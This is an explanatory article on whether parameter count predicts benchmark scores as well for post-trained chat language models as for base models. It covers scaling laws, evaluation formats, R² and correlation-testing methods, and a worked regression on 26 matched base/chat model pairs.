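# Does model size explain the benchmark scores of chat language models as well as it explains those of base models?

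## Base models, chat models and why size might explain them differently

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. These networks vary greatly in size, and larger ones usually score higher on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The size of an openly released model is also easy to find because it is usually in the name. For example, Qwen3-8B has about 8 billion parameters. Size is therefore a convenient rough guide to ability, but how good a guide it is may depend on the version of the model being tested. Many developers release both a base model, trained on raw text, and a chat model, which is the base model trained further to answer people.

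### From base model to chat model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the network over a vast body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its weights so that it assigns more probability to the token that comes next. The result is the base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, describes a base model as continuing the user's text rather than answering it. Given a quiz question, the model may supply the answer, or it may write more quiz questions, since many web pages continue that way.

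Post-training is all the training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate good responses to instructions, which makes it answer a prompt instead of continuing it. Preference tuning uses pairs of the model's own answers, labeled to show which one people preferred. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems that a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code with tests, and the training strengthens whatever led to a pass.

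Few developers publish every stage of a chat model's training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did so in *Olmo 3* for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They pretrained the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens of selected material heavy in mathematics and code, and finally on long documents. From each base model they made an Instruct model, which answers directly, and a Think model, which writes out its reasoning first. For the first 32-billion-parameter Think model, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training about nine. Post-training nonetheless had large effects. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 43.8, and a later Think model, given three more weeks of reinforcement learning, scored 96.2. The two scores come from different test suites, so the exact difference means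 little, but the change in test set-up is unlikely to account for most of it.

Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and written-out reasoning late in Olmo's base training to prepare the model for post-training. This makes the distinction between base and chat models less clear, because a recent base model may already have been trained on much of what post-training teaches.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

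The parameter count of a model, N, is the number of weights that training adjusts. The number of training tokens, D, is the amount of text the developer ran through it. Pretraining compute, C, is the arithmetic this took, and Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the usual estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about four more. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its largest Llama model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers by six gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

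Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. *UberWeb* (2026), which tabulates the training compute of several recent open models, uses the active count in the formula.

N, D and C all exclude post-training, so a base model and the chat model made from it have the same values for all three. Size therefore can't explain any difference between their scores.

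### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 school science questions in its test set, and MMLU has 14,042 questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. Both are multiple choice, but there is still plenty of room for argument about a model's score.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, illustrates the problem with a question about what the Earth's core mainly consists of: basalt, iron, magma or quartz. In the lettered format, which resembles a school exam, the prompt lists the options as A to D, and the evaluator checks which letter the model gives the highest probability. In the cloze format, the prompt holds only the question, and the evaluator tries each option as the continuation and takes the most probable one,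 usually after correcting for length. This is closer to the text prediction models learn in pretraining, but it cannot handle an option such as "none of the above". On other benchmarks, including most of those for mathematics, the model writes out a solution and a program picks out the final answer. Evaluators often include a few solved examples in the prompt to show what kind of answer they want.

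### What the scaling laws established

The best-known results on size concern loss, not scores. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text: it is high when the model gave little probability to the tokens that came next. Kaplan and colleagues trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with enough data, loss falls as a power law in size:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84, whether the model starts with ten million parameters or a hundred million. Equal ratios of size reduce the loss by equal proportions, which is why later analysts plot results against the logarithm of the parameter count.

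Developers read this as a reason to build very large models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a poor use of compute. They trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since text is never fully predictable. The term with N is the extra loss from the network's finite size, and the term with D is the extra loss from finite training data. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion as the compute budget grows. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on the same compute budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of benchmarks and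 scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points higher. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other groups have also found roughly equal growth.

The result became a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers of small models now deliberately use far more, because a small model with long training is cheap to run. The figures below come from Hoffmann and colleagues for the first two models, from Meta's report for Llama and from *UberWeb* for the last two.

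| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Pretraining compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | about 1 | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DatologyAI 8B | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 125 | 4.8 × 10²² |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

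The last two models are the same size, but one took about 36 times as much compute as the other. A regression on size alone predicts the same score for both, so size can't fully explain benchmark scores, even among base models.

### Why a smooth loss can give an uneven score

Even if loss followed size exactly, benchmark scores might not. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the steps from loss to score on multiple-choice tests. The evaluator starts with the probability the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it might have produced. The evaluator then discards all continuations except the listed options, rescales the remaining probabilities, and marks the question right only if the correct option has the highest one.

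A larger model can give the right answer more probability and still do worse on a multiple-choice question, because the probability of a wrong option can rise even more. For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 0.03 and the most probable wrong answer 0.02, while a larger model gives them 0.06 and 0.07. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer, but it gets the question wrong where the small model got it right. Forecasting accuracy therefore also requires knowing how the probabilities of wrong answers change, which the scaling laws for loss do not cover.

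Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much the scoring method weakens the correlation between compute and scores on individual questions in five model families. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when only the listed options were considered, and it was lower still when answers were simply marked right or wrong. They found the same pattern on their other benchmarks.

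Scores also have a floor and a ceiling, which loss does not have in the same way. A model that guesses among four options gets 25%, and a model may improve for a long time before its score rises above that level. Scores can still be forecast. Meta used much smaller models to predict the ARC-Challenge score of its 405-billion-parameter model. It predicted the log-probability of the right answer from compute, then converted that to accuracy with an S-shaped curve, and the forecast was only slightly low. But the small models that set the compute trend shared one developer's data mix, which makes forecasting much easier than it is across developers.

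### Two opposed expectations

Post-training will arguably weaken the link between model size and benchmark score. Developers post-train with different methods, data and aims, and these differences add to those that already existed between the base models.

The cleanest evidence comes from chat models that different teams built on the same base model. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) compared three built on Llama 3.1 70B: Hermes 3, Meta's own Instruct version and their own Tülu 3. They averaged 68.5, 74.1 and 76.2 over twelve evaluations, and scored 41.9, 56.4 and 63.0 on MATH. All three have the same size, pretraining tokens and pretraining compute, so the whole spread is due to post-training. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 averaged 65.1, so a nearly ninefold increase in size, with much the same recipe, raised the average by 11.1 points, compared with the 7.7-point spread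 between recipes at 70B.

Size leaves a lot of this variation unexplained, though how much depends on the test. On MMLU, the three models score within five points of each other. Training recipes can also change the effect of size. For example, Meta used its largest Llama model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, which should narrow the gap between them.

The answer format gives a reason to expect the opposite. A base model that has learned the science but not how to respond with a letter will fail a lettered test. Gu and colleagues tried 15 base models on ARC-Challenge, and the eight weakest scored close to chance in the lettered format but above chance in the cloze format, which has no letters. One 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B-0424, began to handle lettered MMLU questions only after about 400 billion tokens of training. Strong models score lower without letters. Published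 scores for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, each with 25 solved examples in the prompt, are 78.6 with letters and 60.2 without.

No single format suits every test, either. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that 22 models averaged 77.8 with letters and 41.5 with cloze on ARC-Challenge. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose how a passage continues, the averages were 34.4 with letters and 70.8 with cloze. Solved examples in the prompt narrowed such gaps but did not close them.

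Two base models of equal size and knowledge might score 40 points apart if only one has picked up the lettered format, and size could explain none of that gap. If post-training teaches both to answer in the required form, the gap disappears, and size should explain a larger share of the remaining differences in scores among models.

The evidence that post-training makes a model less sensitive to its prompt is mixed. Chatterjee and colleagues, in *POSIX* (2024), measured how much models react to changes in a prompt that preserve its meaning, such as spelling errors and rewordings. For several kinds of change, the instruction-tuned versions reacted more than their base models. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) likewise found that conventional instruction tuning often made a model more sensitive. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*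 (2026) treats the question as open and points out that low sensitivity in a fine-tuned model proves little unless someone also tested the model before fine-tuning. These studies deal mainly with the wording of prompts, and a model can be sensitive to wording yet still reliably answer with a letter. But Lambert and colleagues remark that many of the lowest scores in their tables came from chat models that failed to follow the format of the examples or fell into repetition, so post-training evidently does not teach every model the format. Where a base model has already seen instruction data, as Olmo 3 has, post-training also has less format noise to remove.

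### Why it matters to a forecaster, and the exact question

People mostly use chat models, but scaling research mostly measures base models. Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their laws to pretraining loss. When Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) assembled 92 open models to predict benchmark scores in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, they left out every model with additional post-training, with good reason, because including them would have added a large source of variation. But a company that wants to know how well next year's 70-billion-parameter assistant will do, or a government that wants to know what such assistants will be capable of, needs predictions for post-trained models. Applying a trend from base models to chat models assumes that post-training leaves the link between size and score about as tight as it was. If the link is looser among chat models, the forecast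 needs wider error bars, and if it is tighter, size predicts their scores better than the base-model studies suggest.

The assumption is easy to test in principle. Take a set of base models and the chat models made from them, give all of them the same benchmark, and fit the same line to each group separately:

score = a + b × log(parameters) + residual

Each fit yields an R², the share of the variance in scores that the line accounts for. A lower R² for chat models than for base models would fit the view that differences between recipes dominate, while a higher one would fit the view that post-training mainly removes format noise. Similar values would be harder to interpret, because both effects could be small, or both could be large and cancel out.

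## How to set up the comparison and measure the fit

The R² values of the two fitted lines depend heavily on the choice of models, size measure and benchmark scores. It is best to make these choices before looking at any results, and to make them the same way for base and chat models.

### Matched pairs or separate pools

The cleanest design pairs each base model with the chat model its developer made from it. The two groups then have the same sizes, families and pretraining, so none of these can explain a difference between their R² values. The worked comparison in the next section uses 26 such pairs.

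The alternative is to treat all the base models and all the chat models on a leaderboard as two separate pools. This gives more models and includes chat models whose developers never released the base version. But the chat pool may span a wider range of sizes or draw on more developers, and either would change R² even if post-training had no effect on the relationship between size and score. Separate pools are therefore a poor way to learn what post-training changed, though they suit someone who only wants to know how well size predicts the scores of the chat models people use.

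Some base models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, have several chat versions, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing one. The obvious choice is the developer's own release. An analyst who always chose the highest scorer would be studying the best attainable scores, and quantile regression is a better tool for that.

Many of the thousands of models on public leaderboards are near-copies, which is a reason not to keep every version. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They used a clustering program to remove near-duplicates, which left 2,680. They then dropped models that were no longer on the site, and finally those that had nearly the same name and the same parameter count as another, which left 591.

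Their results barely changed between the larger and smaller samples, so the duplicates did little harm to the estimates themselves. The harm is to the apparent precision. All fine-tunes of one base model have the same size and much the same knowledge, so the hundredth adds little that the first did not. Survey statisticians have a formula for this:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of fine-tunes per base model, and ρ is the share of the variance around the line that comes from differences between base models. If a pool has 500 chat models, 100 built on each of five base models, and ρ is 0.8, the effective number is about six. An analyst who enters 500 into the usual formulas will get confidence intervals about nine times too narrow.

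Relying on a single family has the opposite problem. A line through its models can fit very well because one developer made them all in much the same way, but that fit is little evidence of how well size explains scores across developers. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that each family has its own slope and intercept. It adds, in a passage quoted in *Sloth* (2024), another paper on predicting benchmark scores, that scaling studies of post-training often use only three to five models from one family.

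### Total parameters, active parameters or compute

The analyst should use the logarithm of the parameter count, not the count itself. This matches the form of the scaling laws. Most open models are small and a few are enormous, so with raw counts those few largely determine the fitted line. Ilić and Gignac used raw counts and had to drop two models, of 180 and 238 billion parameters, as outliers. Even then, a curve fitted significantly better than a line, with ability rising steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and slowly beyond 30 billion. A logarithmic scale removes much of that bend. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect R², but base 2 is convenient because the slope is then the number of points gained per doubling of the parameter count.

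Mixture-of-experts models have two sizes, the total parameter count and the count active for each token. For Trinity Large, the total is almost five doublings above the active count, so if the fitted line rises three points per doubling, the choice of count changes the model's predicted score by about 15 points. One reason to use the total is that every parameter can store something the model learned. But the active count determines the computation done on each token, and it is the count that belongs in the formula for pretraining compute. Neither is clearly right, so a sensible course is to choose one for the main analysis, repeat the fit with the other, and then repeat it without these models. If the ranking of the two R² values changes across these fits, the result is inconclusive.

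Pretraining compute, the other candidate, reflects the number of training tokens as well as model size, so it should usually fit better across developers. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 96% between the training compute of base models and a composite score of their abilities. The drawback is that compute data can be missing. The underlying study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), used published compute figures where they existed and otherwise the standard estimate from parameters and tokens, but still had estimates for only 21 of its 26 chat models.

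Using training compute instead of size also changes the question, because someone who knows only that a model has 70 billion parameters can't use a line fitted to compute. Fitting compute is still worthwhile as a second step. If R² rises sharply when compute replaces size, differences in the amount of training data probably explain much of the variation in scores that size didn't.

### One benchmark or a composite

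Results on a single benchmark are easy to interpret but can be very noisy, partly because the number of questions is limited. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error of the score is about 0.4 points on MMLU, 1.5 points on the much shorter ARC-Challenge, and over three points on a test of 250 questions. Model size cannot explain this sampling error, so a short test will have a lower R² than a long one even if both measure the same ability.

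Benchmarks also differ in how much their scores depend on size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) used 4,395 leaderboard models to fit a curve of score against log parameters for each of 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. R² ranged from 0.12 on Web of Lies to 0.52 on Ruin Names, so an analyst who tries only one task could get a misleading picture of how much size matters.

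A composite of many benchmarks is steadier. The simplest is an average. Ren and colleagues instead calculated a capabilities score from twelve benchmarks, among them MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MATH. They first standardized each benchmark by subtracting the models' mean score and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a test with widely spread results would not dominate. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weights that make the weighted sum vary as much as possible from model to model:

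capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's standardized score on one benchmark. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise the sum could grow without limit. This weighted sum is the first principal component. Benchmarks whose scores rise and fall with the others get larger weights. When a reader asked why this was better than an average, adamk replied that it gives more weight to the benchmarks that best separate the models, but suspected that an average would lead to very similar conclusions.

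Ren and colleagues calculated scores separately for base and chat models, so each score only places a model relative to others in its own group. Llama-3 70B has a score of 4.47 as a base model and 4.58 as a chat model, but the difference does not mean that post-training improved it. The R² values for the two groups can still be compared, because shifting or stretching a scale does not change R². However, the benchmark weights may also differ between the groups, in which case the two composites do not measure quite the same thing. An analyst with the full benchmark results can avoid these problems by standardizing both groups together and using one set of weights.

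Kearns also objects that principal component analysis treats all the variation in the scores as if it reflected shared abilities. If some base models do badly on a test only because they cannot answer with a letter, their capabilities scores will partly reflect that failure. Factor analysis, a related method common in psychology, gives each benchmark its own error term, which can absorb such effects. It helps less when many of the benchmarks use letters, because those benchmarks then share the effect.

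### The same prompts or each group's own

If both groups get identical prompts, any difference in their scores comes from the models, but the same prompt may not suit both groups equally well. A test with lettered options lowers the scores of base models that have not learned the format, and chat models may do worse when a prompt lacks the markers that normally surround a user's message. Scoring by the most probable letter, as in the data Kearns used, produces an answer for every model, even a base model that has not learned to connect the letters with the options.

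Testing base and chat models each in their usual format comes closer to measuring what each group can do, but then the test differs between the groups. A lower R² for chat models might only mean that their version of the test was noisier.

The best solution is to test both base and chat models in both the lettered and cloze formats, then compare the four values of R². If size explains more of the variation in scores for chat models than for base models in the lettered format but not in the cloze format, format noise among the base models is the likely reason. If the gap is the same in both formats, the format is probably not the cause. Using both formats does not remove the effect of training on the test task, which can raise scores in either one.

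### Correlation, the fitted line and R²

Let x be the logarithm of a model's size and y its score, with means x̄ and ȳ over n models. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

It runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's rank correlation is the same calculation applied to ranks. When no two models tie, it reduces to a simpler form, where d is the difference between a model's rank in size and its rank in score:

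r_s = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Rank correlation equals 1 whenever every larger model scores higher, whether by one point or by thirty. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, uses it to compare benchmarks because scores level off as models approach the maximum. But ranks discard how far apart the models are, which a forecaster needs to know.

The regression line is the one that makes the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. Its slope and intercept are:

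b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

a = ȳ − b × x̄

The residual e is a model's actual score minus a + bx. Two measures of fit follow from the residuals:

R² = 1 − Σe² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

residual standard deviation = √[Σe² / (n − 2)]

For a straight line with one predictor, R² is the square of Pearson's r. R² is a proportion, while the residual standard deviation is in score points. If the residual standard deviation is 4, a typical model's score is about four points above or below the line.

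### Why a narrow range of sizes lowers R²

Four invented sets of six models show how these measures behave. The models in sets A, C and D have 0.5, 2, 8, 32, 128 and 512 billion parameters, and those in set B have 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 billion.

| Set | Scores, from smallest model to largest | Points per doubling | Residual standard deviation | R² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
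| A | 35, 51, 52, 60, 65, 67 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| B: narrower range | 44, 57, 55, 60, 62, 61 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| C: more scatter | 30, 56, 52, 62, 66, 64 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| D: flatter, less scatter | 45, 53, 53.5, 57.5, 60, 61 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Sets A and B follow the same line, score = 43 + 3 × log₂(billions of parameters), and their six residuals are identical. Size is exactly as useful for predicting a score in one as in the other, and the typical error is the same four points. Yet R² falls from 0.91 to 0.71. The reason is clear once R² is written another way:

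R² = b²Σ(x − x̄)² / [b²Σ(x − x̄)² + Σe²]

The first term, which also appears in the denominator, is the variation due to size. Halving the spread of log sizes cuts this term to a quarter, from 630 to 157.5, while the residual term stays at 64. If the six models ranged only from 8 to 45 billion parameters, with the same line and residuals, R² would be 0.38.

Statisticians call this restriction of range, and it makes R² values from different studies hard to compare. Epoch AI gives an example from correlations between benchmarks. METR's Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI can complete, includes results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order, so its correlations with other benchmarks are high. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so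 its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

Set C has the same R² as set B for a different reason. Its models cover the full range of sizes but have twice the scatter. A fall in R² from 0.91 to 0.71 could therefore mean either that the models became less predictable or that they became more alike in size. Matched pairs remove this ambiguity because both groups contain the same sizes.

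But they do not separate the effect of slope from the effect of scatter. In set D, each doubling adds half as many points as in set A and the scatter is also half as large, so R² is again 0.91. Post-training could plausibly do this, for instance if a developer used its largest model to improve the smaller ones. An analyst who looked only at R² would miss that the gain from extra size had halved.

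The slope measures how much scores rise with log model size, and R² measures the share of the variance in scores associated with size. A reader commenting on the post by adamk and colleagues noted that the slope equals the correlation, r, times the standard deviation of the scores divided by that of the log sizes. Once r is known, the slope therefore adds only the ratio of the two standard deviations. That ratio matters here because post-training can change the spread of the scores. The slope, residual standard deviation and R² are best reported together.

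### When to use a curve

A straight line has no floor or ceiling, but a test score has both. Kearns therefore fits an S-shaped curve borrowed from the theory of examinations:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−α(x − β)])

Here c is the score from guessing, which is 0.25 when there are four options. The curve is halfway between c and a perfect score when x equals β, and α sets how steeply it rises.

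On a four-option test with β at 8 billion parameters and α equal to 1 per doubling, models of 0.5, 2, 8, 32 and 128 billion parameters would score 26, 34, 63, 91 and 99. Quadrupling the size adds about 8 points at either end and 29 in the middle. A straight line through these five points still has an R² of 0.96, so a line fits well when models cover the whole curve evenly. But if the models have 0.125, 0.5, 2 and 8 billion parameters, most of them are near the floor, and the line's R² drops to 0.78. Size determines all of these scores exactly, so the unexplained 22% comes only from fitting a line instead of the curve.

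This can distort a comparison of base and chat models. In a lettered test, several weak base models may score close to chance while their chat versions score well above it. A line would then fit the base models worse, partly because of the floor. On an easy test, a line may fit the chat models worse because their scores are close to the ceiling. A line is good enough if nearly all the scores are well away from both limits. Otherwise the analyst should fit the curve to both groups, even if only one has scores near a limit, and calculate R² from the residuals as before.

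Another way is to transform the scores and then fit a line. Kearns does this for part of his analysis, using log[(score − c) / (1 − score)], where c is the chance score. But this is undefined for a model that scores at or below chance, and it greatly magnifies small differences between scores just above chance.

### Testing the difference between two R² values

Suppose R² is 0.81 for 30 base models (a correlation of 0.9) and 0.64 for the 30 chat models made from them (a correlation of 0.8). Under the usual assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for R² is 0.64 to 0.91 for the base models and 0.38 to 0.81 for the chat models. Because the intervals overlap a good deal, many readers would conclude that the difference could easily be chance.

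*Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to interpreting household health surveys, explains that two estimates differ significantly if their 95% intervals do not overlap, but that they may also differ significantly when the intervals do overlap. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists inferring no significant difference from overlapping intervals among common misreadings. Each interval describes the uncertainty in one estimate, not the uncertainty in the difference between the two.

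With matched pairs, overlap is even less informative. If a developer has unusually good training data, its base and chat models will probably both lie above their fitted lines. Including that developer moves both correlations in a similar way, so much of the variation due to which developers are in the sample cancels out when the analyst subtracts one correlation from the other.

Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, describe free software for comparing correlations and set out which test fits which design. For separate pools they list Fisher's z, which assumes the two groups are unrelated. Matched pairs need a test for correlations that share a variable. The shared variable here is size, which post-training leaves unchanged. Williams's test is the usual choice:

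t = (r₁ − r₂) × √{(n − 3)(1 + r₁₂) / [2K + r̄² × (n − 3)/(n − 1) × (1 − r₁₂)³]}

K = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

In these formulas, r₁ is the correlation between size and the base scores, r₂ is the correlation between size and the chat scores, r̄ is the mean of r₁ and r₂, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the base and chat scores. The analyst compares t with Student's t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. Since r₁ and r₂ are both positive in practice, testing whether they are equal also tests whether the two R² values are equal.

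In the example, an r₁₂ of 0.9 gives a t of 2.66 and a p-value of 0.013, even though the intervals overlap. An r₁₂ of 0.8 gives a t of 1.94 and a p-value of 0.06. If the same two correlations came from unrelated pools of 30 models each, Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.17. To judge the difference between two published R² values, a reader therefore also needs r₁₂ or the scores from which to calculate it.

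García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, compared ten tests for this situation on simulated data. Five had false-positive rates too far from the intended 5%. Of the rest, he slightly preferred Williams's. He also found that the power to detect a given difference rises with r₁₂, as it does in the example. None of the tests was reliable under every departure from a normal distribution. Strongly skewed data and mixtures with occasional extreme values badly distorted the error rates, which is another reason to take logarithms of parameter counts. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) raises the same concern about normality and uses resampling instead.

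A more serious problem for language models is that Williams's test assumes the pairs are independent, but models in one family share data, architecture and post-training methods. If eight of the 30 pairs come from one developer, they carry less information than eight pairs from eight developers, and the p-value will usually be too small.

Resampling whole families deals with this more directly:

1. Group the pairs by family.
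2. Draw families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Include every pair from each family drawn, keeping each base model with its chat model.
4. Calculate R² for the base models and for the chat models, and record the difference.
5. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded differences is an approximate confidence interval.

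The method doesn't require a normal distribution and works equally well with a curve or a rank correlation. Its weakness is that there are seldom many families, and with fewer than about ten, the interval is rough and tends to be too narrow. Leaving out one family at a time then helps to show how much the difference depends on each. If removing a single developer's family reverses the sign of the difference, the result depends on that developer and not on post-training in general.

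### Variance captured by a component and variance explained by size

Ren and colleagues report that their capabilities component captures 78.3% of the variance in scores among base models and 70.8% among chat models. These percentages don't measure how well size explains the scores, because their calculation doesn't use size. Randomly shuffling the parameter counts among the models would leave both percentages unchanged, while the R² for size would fall close to zero.

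The component's share measures how well the benchmarks agree with each other. Each of the twelve standardized benchmarks has a variance of 1, so the total is 12, and a share of 78.3% means that the capabilities score has a variance of about 9.4. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation r, the share would be (1 + 11r)/12. Ren and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.675 between benchmarks for chat models, which gives 70% by this formula, almost exactly the share they report. The lower share for chat models therefore means that a model's result on one benchmark predicts its results on the others somewhat less well. The link between size and the capabilities score could still be weaker, stronger or unchanged for chat models.

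A factor can account for much of the variance in scores even when model size explains less than half of the variation in that factor. In Kearns's leaderboard data, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks had in common, but log parameters explained only 47% of the variation in that factor. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance in test scores. Its correlation with the raw parameter count was 0.54 (R² = 0.29).

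Scores on different benchmarks can be correlated for reasons other than model size. Better training data, for example, may improve many results at once. Kearns subtracted the score expected from a model's size from its actual score on each task, then compared what remained across tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so models that did better than expected for their size on one task tended to do so on others.

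## A worked comparison of 26 pairs of models

To learn which AI safety benchmarks merely track general ability, Ren and colleagues measured that ability in both base and chat models, and their scores suit a matched comparison well. A later version of their paper lists capabilities scores for 27 base models and 26 chat models, all released openly in 2023 or 2024.

### The models and their scores

One of the base models, Yi 9B, has no chat partner on the list. The others form 26 pairs from nine families: eight from Qwen1.5; three each from Llama-2, Falcon and Mistral AI; two each from Llama-3, Gemma, Yi and DeepSeek; and one from DBRX. The models range from 0.5 to 180 billion parameters, a factor of 360.

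The scores come from twelve benchmarks that cover school science, exam and medical knowledge, logic, common sense, mathematics and predicting a passage's last word. Nine use accuracy as the metric. The other three (MATH, the easier mathematics test GSM8K, and BIG-Bench Hard) compare the model's final answer with the correct one. Ren and colleagues took the benchmark weights from rank correlations, which keeps a few extreme models from having too much influence.

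The average score in each group is about zero, so a negative score only means that a model did worse than its group's average. The scores have a standard deviation of about three in both groups, and one point does not equal one percentage point on any test.

The size in the name is accurate enough for most models, but the names of mixture-of-experts models can mislead. The name Mixtral 8x7B suggests 56 billion parameters, but Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* gives a total of 46.7 billion, of which 12.9 billion are active. Mistral AI's *Cheaper, Better, Faster, Stronger* (2024) gives 141 billion total and 39 billion active parameters for Mixtral 8x22B, and Databricks' *Introducing DBRX* gives 132 billion total and 36 billion active for DBRX. The main fit below uses the totals.

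We calculated the regressions in this section for this reference, using the published scores. The table shows ten of the 26 pairs, with each model's residual from the regression line for its group.

| Pair | Billions of parameters | Base score | Chat score | Base residual | Chat residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 0.5 | −7.80 | −7.56 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 2 | −4.14 | −4.07 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
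| Falcon 7B | 7 | −3.59 | −3.69 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | 8 | 0.43 | 1.10 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 14 | 0.86 | −0.65 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 | 2.47 | 3.35 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 70 | 4.47 | 4.58 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 72 | 2.14 | 0.76 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| Falcon 180B | 180 | 2.75 | 2.59 | −1.8 | −1.6 |

### The two fitted lines

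With size in billions of parameters, the lines through all 26 pairs are:

base score = −5.44 + 4.41 × log₁₀(size)

chat score = −5.11 + 4.14 × log₁₀(size)

For Llama-3 70B, log₁₀(70) is 1.845, so the chat line gives a score of about 2.5. The model's actual score is 4.58, which leaves a residual of about 2.1.

In this sample, size explains the scores of chat models almost as well as it explains those of base models, with an R² of 0.83 for chat models and 0.87 for base models. The residual standard deviation is 1.3 points for chat models and 1.2 for base models. On the chat line, 1.3 points corresponds to about a doubling of size, so a typical chat model scores about the same as an average chat model roughly twice or half its size.

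The gap of 0.04 in R² could easily be due to chance. The correlation between size and score is 0.932 for base models and 0.910 for chat models, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.955 with each other. Williams's test gives a t of about 0.97 and a p-value of about 0.34. With correlations this high, the gap in R² would have to be about 0.09 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Size and score could therefore still be modestly less correlated for chat models than for base models, but a much weaker correlation would have been obvious.

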